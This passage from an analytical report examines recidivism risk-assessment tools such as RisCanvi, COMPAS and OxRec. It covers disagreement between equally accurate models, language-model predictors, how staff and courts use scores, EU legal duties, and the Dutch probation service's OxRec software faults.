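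The result also depends on how the researchers built the pool, because all 78 models came from the same search method, data and rules on progress and equality. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that other equally accurate models might change more people's predictions. Earlier researchers often found more disagreement between models, including in the COMPAS data, and *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites evidence that such disagreement disproportionately affects minorities.

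Researchers also disagree about how fairness rules affect agreement between models. Singh and Castillo suggest that their rules may have increased agreement by excluding many models, but *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found that requiring equal results for groups can make predictions for individuals more arbitrary. Both may be right, since a rule can exclude some models and allow others that would otherwise be too inaccurate. A service would have to measure the effect in its own data.

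### The lowest-risk policy

Singh and Castillo propose settling disagreements between models in the prisoner's favour, by giving each person the lowest score from any model in the pool. A person would then be labelled high-risk only if all 78 models rated them high-risk. The rule on progress would still hold, because if progress cannot raise any model's score, it cannot raise the lowest one.

They base the proposal on *favor rei*, the legal principle that doubt should benefit the accused. Spanish law treats the assessment as uncertain, since it requires a "probability judgment" before release. They argue that when equally good models disagree, the prison service should bear the consequences of that uncertainty, not the prisoner. Prisoners usually cannot see the formula, so they cannot show that another valid one would have rated them lower. Under EU law, someone who claims discrimination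 must also produce the initial evidence. The policy in effect gives prisoners automatically what they would have won through a successful objection.

In the 2019 test, the policy had a false positive rate of 27.8%, a false negative rate of 31.1% and a balanced accuracy of 70.6%. It produced about 200 fewer false alarms than SLIM among the 1,881 people but missed about 77 more reoffenders, which is between two and three fewer false alarms for each additional miss. Someone who considers a miss more than about three times as bad as a false alarm should therefore prefer SLIM. Compared with RisCanvi, the policy missed far fewer reoffenders (about 170 instead of 460) but produced far more false alarms (about 370 instead of 70).

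Singh and Castillo found that the policy had higher balanced accuracy than combining the models' predictions, choosing a model at random or using the highest score. They attribute this partly to the training data, because models trained without recent non-reoffenders tend to predict too much reoffending. But they did not compare the policy with raising the cut-off of one model. Under the bell-curve assumption used above, SLIM with a higher cut-off and the same FPR as the policy would have an FNR of about 29%, about as good as the policy's. The case for the policy therefore depends more on its legal reasoning than on its accuracy.

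A weakness in that reasoning is that a larger pool of models produces fewer high-risk labels, because adding a model can lower a person's lowest score but never raise it. Whoever decides how many models to include, and how accurate they must be, therefore also decides how lenient the policy is. The service would have to fix the rules for the pool in advance to keep this from becoming a new source of arbitrariness.

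The policy also makes sense only where a high rating harms the prisoner. At Quatre Camins, violent offenders with a medium or high rating entered a treatment programme, so a prisoner rated low because of a single model's lower score could miss out on useful treatment. Always choosing the lowest score would be dangerous when assessing the risk of self-harm. Singh and Castillo limit their argument to punitive uses, but RisCanvi's ratings inform both restrictions and treatment.

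### Language models as predictors

Large language models can read interviews and case notes, which ordinary formulas cannot use. Early tests on structured records were discouraging. In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o and two other models short descriptions of 1,000 defendants from the COMPAS data and asked whether each would commit another crime within two years. None was more accurate than COMPAS, and all three predicted reoffending too often. Adding a photograph changed the predictions no matter who was in it. Telling the models to avoid discrimination sometimes made them predict reoffending for far fewer people.

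Those models are now old, and the test may even have overstated their performance. The COMPAS records have been public since 2016, so some of the outcomes could have been in the models' training data.

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) also found that, in an experiment on defendants, a language model's judgements explained nothing about recidivism beyond what the ordinary data did. But the ordinary data predicted almost nothing either, so this was a hard test.

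Text seems more promising. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) reports that messages written by residents of a low-security facility helped predict recidivism where few other useful data existed. In *Computational Clinical Judgment*, Laqueur and Copus (2026) asked seven language models to judge the risk of rearrest from 113 transcripts of parole hearings. GPT-5, which had not been trained on arrest outcomes, did better than a machine-learning model trained on 4,000 cases with 91 administrative variables.

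The comparison does not show whether GPT-5 reasoned better or just had better information, since the administrative data did not include what people said at their hearings. The sample is also small. An AUC of 0.70 measured on 113 people would have a margin of error of at least about ±0.10. GPT-5's stated reasons also did not reliably explain its predictions, so a prisoner who disproved those reasons might not have challenged the actual basis of the prediction, whereas a prisoner can check the arithmetic on a SLIM card.

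## How staff, courts and regulators use and check the scores

The decisions people make with a score can be more or less accurate than the score itself. Suppose a tool rates 40 of 100 prisoners high risk, of whom 20 reoffend, and 60 low risk, of whom 10 reoffend. Its ratings are correct for 70 people. Staff then lower ten of the high ratings. If eight of those ten prisoners do not reoffend, the final ratings are correct for 76 people. If only three do not reoffend, the final ratings are correct for 66. The tool's error rates are the same in both cases, so a service that tests only the tool cannot tell whether its staff are making the ratings more accurate.

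### Predictions with and without a score

Between December 2020 and July 2021, researchers in Catalonia tested how much a score helps people predict violent reoffending. They built a logistic regression from the 23 items in RisCanvi's violent recidivism formula, plus age, sex and nationality. Of the 609 participants, 541 were residents of Catalonia recruited online. The other 68 had relevant training: 39 professionals recruited through the Catalan justice department, 25 data scientists (some still students) and four criminology students.

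Each participant judged 11 cases, which the researchers had made by mixing the records of similar prisoners. Three of the 11 reoffended. For each case, they read the items and estimated the person's risk of returning to prison for a new crime within two years. Most then saw the model's estimate and could revise their own, while a control group did not see it. The table shows the average AUCs for the second online round and for the people with training.

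| Who made the prediction | First estimate | After seeing the score |
|---|---|---|
| Online participants, no score | 0.65 | – |
| Online participants, score shown as a probability | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Online participants, score shown relative to other prisoners | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| People with relevant training | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| The model alone | 0.75 | – |

The rise from 0.58 to 0.67 probably exaggerates the benefit of seeing the score. Participants who expected help may have put less effort into their first estimate, and the control group reached 0.65 without help, only 0.02 below the assisted group. But the control group had just 17 members, and few of the differences between people with and without the score were statistically significant.

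The trained participants were more accurate than the online ones, but even with the score they did slightly worse than the model alone. That gap is uncertain because there were only 11 cases. The three reoffenders and eight non-reoffenders form 24 pairs, so ranking one more pair correctly raises a participant's AUC by 0.04. Everyone judged the same cases, so recruiting more participants would not have shown whether the results hold for other prisoners.

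Carlos Castillo, one of the researchers, told El País (2021) that people given RisCanvi's 43 items predict about as well as the tool, with an AUC of around 0.7. Unaided people in the experiment mostly had lower AUCs, but the experiment covered only violent reoffending and used fewer items.

In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave online participants short descriptions of defendants from the COMPAS data and asked whether each would reoffend. According to *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018), people with little or no experience of criminal justice were about as accurate as COMPAS, and no less fair.

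But Dressel and Farid told participants after every answer whether the defendant had reoffended. This feedback let participants learn how common reoffending was and correct their guesses, which a judge or prison psychologist can rarely do. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the test in 2020 and found that people without the feedback did worse than the algorithm.

If people and COMPAS made different mistakes, combining their predictions could still help. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* tested this on Dressel and Farid's data. People and COMPAS disagreed about many defendants, but combining their predictions brought no significant improvement.

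### Following a score or ignoring it

People can rely on a score too much, which researchers call automation bias, or too little. One form of relying too little is algorithm aversion, in which people stop using a tool after seeing it make a mistake, even though it predicts better than they do. In the Catalan experiment, specialists in prisons and criminology changed their estimate in 37% of cases after seeing the model's, compared with 26% for online participants and 13% for data scientists. The model usually predicted better than the participant, so these changes were not necessarily automation bias.

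The researchers also held group discussions with 13 of the trained participants. Several said they had rushed through the early cases but slowed down when the model disagreed with them. Data scientists tended to move their estimate halfway towards the model's. The prison specialists sometimes did the same, but kept their own estimate when they felt sure of it. They wanted software to support their judgement, and none wanted it to decide alone.

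The specialists and data scientists also interpreted percentages differently. The specialists considered a risk above 30% high, while some data scientists did not consider even a 50% risk high. Two people who estimate the same percentage risk for a prisoner could therefore recommend different decisions.

### RisCanvi in daily use

Staff can change a RisCanvi rating openly or influence it through the answers they enter. Some professionals in the group discussions said they sometimes offset a severe answer on one item with a milder answer on another, so that the result matches their own view of the prisoner. A count of formally changed ratings would miss this, and so could overstate how often the formula and staff independently agree.

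When staff adjust their answers to change the rating, accuracy tests become harder to interpret. The adjustment may improve the rating if staff know something important that the 43 items leave out, but if they are prejudiced against a prisoner, the rating reflects that prejudice while appearing objective. One participant said that some colleagues code the items more punitively and others more protectively.

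Staff also have a reason not to lower high ratings. They may have to defend the change if the prisoner then commits a serious crime. If a rating is too high, the prisoner stays in a stricter regime, and nobody can show that releasing them would have gone well.

The rating then goes to other decision-makers, including the treatment boards in Catalan prisons, which decide on leave and on moves between regimes thousands of times a year. According to *Las Juntas de Tratamiento en prisión* (2025), critics have often called the law too vague about how to judge a prisoner's behaviour and progress, which leaves the boards a lot of discretion.

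Correcting a rating helps a prisoner only if the prosecutor and the judge accept the correction. Prosecutors can challenge a move to the open regime. El Món's *Aquests són els motius del bloqueig sistemàtic de la fiscalia* (2026) reports on a study by Albert González-Jiménez, a criminologist at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, who concludes that prosecutors take a defensive approach and obstruct the release of people they consider dangerous. Psychologists in the group discussions worried that a judge might also set aside their report and rely on the tool's result.

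Many prisoners have no current assessment. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) describes research by Antonio Andrés Pueyo and David Férez-Mangas on incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022, including assaults, self-harm and disturbances. Of the 7,302 prisoners involved, 5,785 (79%) had no valid assessment at the time. Staff had either not assessed them or had let the assessment pass its six-month limit.

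The figure counts only the complete version of RisCanvi, so some of these prisoners may have had a screening result. The justice department added that some had just arrived or were awaiting trial. A prison educator told Ara that staff may postpone the complete assessment if the screening raises no concern, and that psychiatric information can take time to obtain.

The 79% alone does not show that missing assessments led to violence. Researchers would also need to know how many prisoners not involved in incidents lacked a valid assessment. In December 2024, about 68% of all Catalan prisoners had a complete assessment and about 80% had some kind of assessment, but those figures are from a later period and do not show how many assessments had expired. If violence is most common soon after arrival, many of those involved would lack an assessment even in a prison that assessed everyone on schedule.

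The department also told Ara that RisCanvi's "level of success" was 75% to 80%, without saying what this measured. The department attributed the tool's occasional false negatives to its high sensitivity, but a highly sensitive tool has few false negatives by definition. In the official audit, the complete version missed most general reoffenders.

### What changed when services introduced a tool

A field evaluation compares decisions and outcomes before and after a service starts using a tool, or between places that do and do not use it. Richard Berk (2017) studied machine-learning forecasts given to Pennsylvania's parole board. The forecasts did not noticeably change the share of prisoners the board released, but seemed to change which ones. Berk concluded that rearrests fell for both violent and non-violent crimes.

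A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Megan Stevenson (2018) found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* that judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges went back to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes by defendants awaiting trial also increased.

*Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study based on interviews with judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, found that most of the judges ignored a new risk tool for sentencing. The study attributes this mainly to local court customs, poor communication with judges, and changes that had weakened the tool after public opposition.

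A tool's effect is hard to separate from other changes that happen at the same time. A new law may come with more staff or more political pressure to release people, and crime may be rising or falling anyway. Berk's and Stevenson's results also concern different decisions, so they cannot show that parole boards use scores better than judges do.

### Conditional release and reoffending

Prisons often use scores to choose low-risk people for early release. Whether this reduces crime depends on how early release affects people at each level of risk. The scores predict reoffending but do not measure that effect.

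Karimi-Haghighi, Castillo and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of conditional release on violent and general recidivism*, studied 22,726 people released from prison in Spain, using records that included RisCanvi items and scores. They compared people who left early under conditions with people who served their full sentence, and looked for reoffending within two to five years of release. A simple comparison would be misleading because staff choose lower-risk people for conditional release. These invented figures show the problem:

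| Risk | Reoffended after conditional release | Reoffended after full sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 of 80 (10%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| High | 8 of 20 (40%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| All | 16 of 100 (16%) | 43 of 100 (43%) |

Conditional release seems to lower reoffending by 27 percentage points, but the real difference is 5 points among low-risk people and 10 among high-risk people. Inverse propensity weighting corrects this overestimate by counting each person as 1 divided by the probability of the treatment they received. High-risk people had a 20% chance of conditional release, so each one who got it counts as five people. Low-risk people had an 80% chance, so each one who got it counts as 1.25. After weighting, the reoffending rate is 25% with conditional release and 32.5% with a full sentence, a difference of 7.5 points.

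The researchers also matched people who had similar chances of conditional release. A third method added a model of reoffending to the weights, and it gives a correct estimate if either that model or the model of release is right. They analysed men and women separately and found that conditional release significantly reduced both general and violent reoffending.

They also found that giving it only to low-risk people would not prevent the most reoffending. In the invented example, 100 extra places would prevent five people from reoffending if all went to low-risk prisoners, and ten if all went to high-risk prisoners.

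None of these methods can correct for differences missing from the records. If staff chose people for conditional release who were more determined to change, and the RisCanvi items did not capture this, the effect of their determination would be wrongly attributed to conditional release. The follow-up also begins when each person leaves prison, so it does not account for crimes that a longer stay would have prevented. Accounting for these crimes matters most for high-risk people, and could reduce the advantage of releasing them early.

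Karimi-Haghighi and colleagues cite a study of 804 Israeli prisoners that tried to avoid the first problem. Judges refused parole more often when a case came up long after their last break. If the timing had nothing to do with the prisoner, it worked almost like a lottery. The study found that early release reduced reoffending. But a critic of earlier research on judges' breaks argued that judges may schedule cases in a way that produces the same pattern, in which case the timing would not be random.

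### Legal duties when a person decides

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions, and it does not normally apply if a person makes the decision. A prison could therefore argue that it may use any score as long as a committee signs the decision.

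The EU's Court of Justice limited this argument in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score relies heavily on it. A score may therefore count as an automated decision even when staff sign off on it, if they almost always accept it.

The GDPR does not generally cover authorities when they carry out criminal penalties. EU Directive 2016/680 applies instead, and its Article 11 similarly bans solely automated decisions with serious effects unless a law allows them and guarantees at least the right to have a person intervene. Article 11 also does not specify how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated.

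Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Tools such as RisCanvi and OxRec probably fall outside the ban, because they use past convictions and staff make the final assessment.

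Tools that estimate the risk of reoffending without relying solely on profiling are "high-risk" under the EU AI Act. Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of the data, keep technical documentation and test accuracy. People who supervise a tool must be able to understand its limits and override it, and must know about automation bias. Someone affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the tool's role in it.

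The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these rules, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027. Systems that public authorities already use don't have to comply until August 2030, unless their design changes significantly. An old tool can therefore stay in use without meeting the rules for years after new tools must comply, even though its weights are more likely to be outdated.

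It is also unclear whether the Act covers older statistical formulas. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, uses OxRec to examine where classical statistics ends and AI begins. The Act defines AI partly by its ability to infer from data how to produce a result, and its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. On one reading, RisCanvi's general recidivism formula would count as AI because a computer estimated its weights from data, but the violent recidivism formula would not, because experts chose its weights. A prisoner would then have more legal protection against the general recidivism score than against the violent recidivism score, even though both come from the same assessment form.

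### Access to the formula in the Loomis case

The Wisconsin judge who sentenced Eric Loomis had seen his COMPAS scores. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because Northpointe kept the formula secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court ruled against him, reasoning that he could see his scores and check the answers and public records behind them.

Checking the answers can catch errors that change a score, such as a wrong conviction date, but it does not show which answers matter. In RisCanvi's screening formula for violence in prison, for instance, a lack of money can be enough to raise a rating from low to high. A prisoner who saw only the answers could confirm that they were true but would not know that a lack of money had raised the rating.

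The court barred judges from using COMPAS to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and required them to give other reasons for the sentence. It also required reports that include the scores to warn that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies have raised concerns about how the tool classifies minority offenders. The warnings do not include error rates, so judges cannot tell from them how often a high score is wrong.

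Canada's Supreme Court ruled in Ewert that the prison service was responsible for checking its tools, whether or not a prisoner could prove that they did not work.

### OxRec in the Dutch probation service

OxRec shows that publishing a formula does not guarantee that a service uses it correctly. Its weights had been public for years, and the Dutch probation service used it in every report it wrote to advise prosecutors and courts. In February 2026 the Dutch justice inspectorate published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, an investigation into the probation service's algorithms. It found three faults in the OxRec software that had been there since the service introduced the tool in 2018:

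- The formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners had been swapped. This made prisoners' risk look too low and other people's too high.
- The software treated people who had spent less than six months in detention as non-prisoners.
- The weight for drug problems in the general recidivism formula was 0.512 instead of 0.571, which made these people's risk look too low.

The second fault happened to cancel out the first for people with short detentions. The software sent them to the formula labelled "non-prisoners", but because of the swap this was the correct formula for prisoners.

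The wrong drug weight in OxRec had a small effect. The correct weight, 0.571, multiplies the hazard by 1.77, while the wrong one, 0.512, multiplies it by 1.67. A person with a drug problem and a correct risk of 40% would have received a score of about 38%. The swapped formulas probably caused most of the larger errors.

The inspectors simulated the possible combinations of answers and compared the results with and without the faults. In about 21% of cases the tool should have given a different risk category, usually a higher one. For general recidivism, it underestimated the risk in 75% of cases, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. When it overestimated the risk, the average error was 6.2 points. Some errors were larger than 15 points.

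The inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), rounds the 21% up to "approximately a quarter" and says the service used OxRec about 44,000 times a year. If the simulation was representative, roughly 9,000 people a year were placed in the wrong category. But some combinations of answers are much more common than others, so the real number could be higher or lower.

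Nobody has measured how the faults in OxRec affected sentences. The inspectors did not study how much the tool changed the advice that probation staff gave, or how courts used that advice. Westerik, speaking for the probation service, told the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur that she could not rule out that the faults had led to early releases or longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely (DutchNews.nl, 2026).

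Staff were supposed to catch mistakes like these. They had to compare OxRec's result with their own assessment and could depart from it if they gave reasons. But the service encouraged them to accept the result in some situations, and told them in an internal podcast that their judgement without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin. They also did not learn enough about how the tool worked to recognise when it was less reliable, so a probation officer who thought a prisoner's score was too low had good reason to doubt their own view instead.

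The service had also never done the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires for this kind of profiling. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec could lead to ethnic profiling because it used a neighbourhood score. The service judged that there was no discrimination and took no steps to measure or prevent it. The inspectors said that using neighbourhood and income without extra safeguards is unlawful. Westerik replied that there had been enough scientific evidence at the time to treat both as relevant.

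Correcting the software would not settle this dispute, because a neighbourhood score can improve predictions and still disadvantage people with a migration background. The inspectors also did not compare error rates between ethnic groups.

The inspectors told the service about the problems in July 2025. They thought it logical to suspend OxRec if it could not be repaired quickly, but the service warned that this would seriously disrupt its work. The government announced a pause when it sent the report to parliament in February 2026. The tool had been in use for more than seven years, but the Dutch Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, last changed on 16 February, lists it as "in development" and has an empty field for an impact assessment.

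The inspectors found no software faults in three other tools, which the service uses for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. However, researchers had tested only one of them, Static-99R, on Dutch offenders, using data from 1995–2002. A tool can apply its published formula correctly and still misjudge the people it now assesses. Spain's Risk Variables Table has the same weakness. García reports in *Las prisiones españolas usan un algoritmo sin actualizar desde 1993* that nobody has updated it since it was created.

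### Checks that would have caught the faults

Most of these problems would have come to light through simple routine checks:

| Problem | Check |
|---|---|
| OxRec's swapped formulas | Enter one invented prisoner and one non-prisoner, and compare the results with a calculation by hand |
| OxRec's wrong drug weight | Compare every weight in the code with the published list |
| RisCanvi's two different cut-offs for breach of sentence conditions | Compare every cut-off in the code with the design documents |
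| Expired RisCanvi assessments | Count each month how many prisoners have no valid assessment |
| Outdated weights | Compare predicted and actual reoffending every year |

The test cases need to include people close to each rule's limit, such as someone detained for five months. But this case alone would have revealed OxRec's second fault only after someone had put the swapped formulas back in the right place, because the swap gave that person the right result. This is a good reason to repeat all the tests after every repair. The inspectors also recommended checking the software again whenever the service changes an algorithm.

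Checking only the AUC might not have revealed the swap. If the two formulas differed mainly in their baseline risk, swapping them would have barely changed the order of scores among prisoners or among non-prisoners. A calibration test for each group would have shown that more prisoners and fewer non-prisoners reoffended than predicted.

Services could test their staff's decisions in much the same way. Staff would record their own estimate before seeing the score, then the final rating and the reason for any change. After two years, the service could compare the estimate, the score and the final rating with whether the person reoffended. This would show whether staff improve the ratings when they override the tool, and whether they do so equally well across groups. The service would still have to allow for the selective labels problem, because it can't observe whether people who stayed in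 prison would have reoffended if released.
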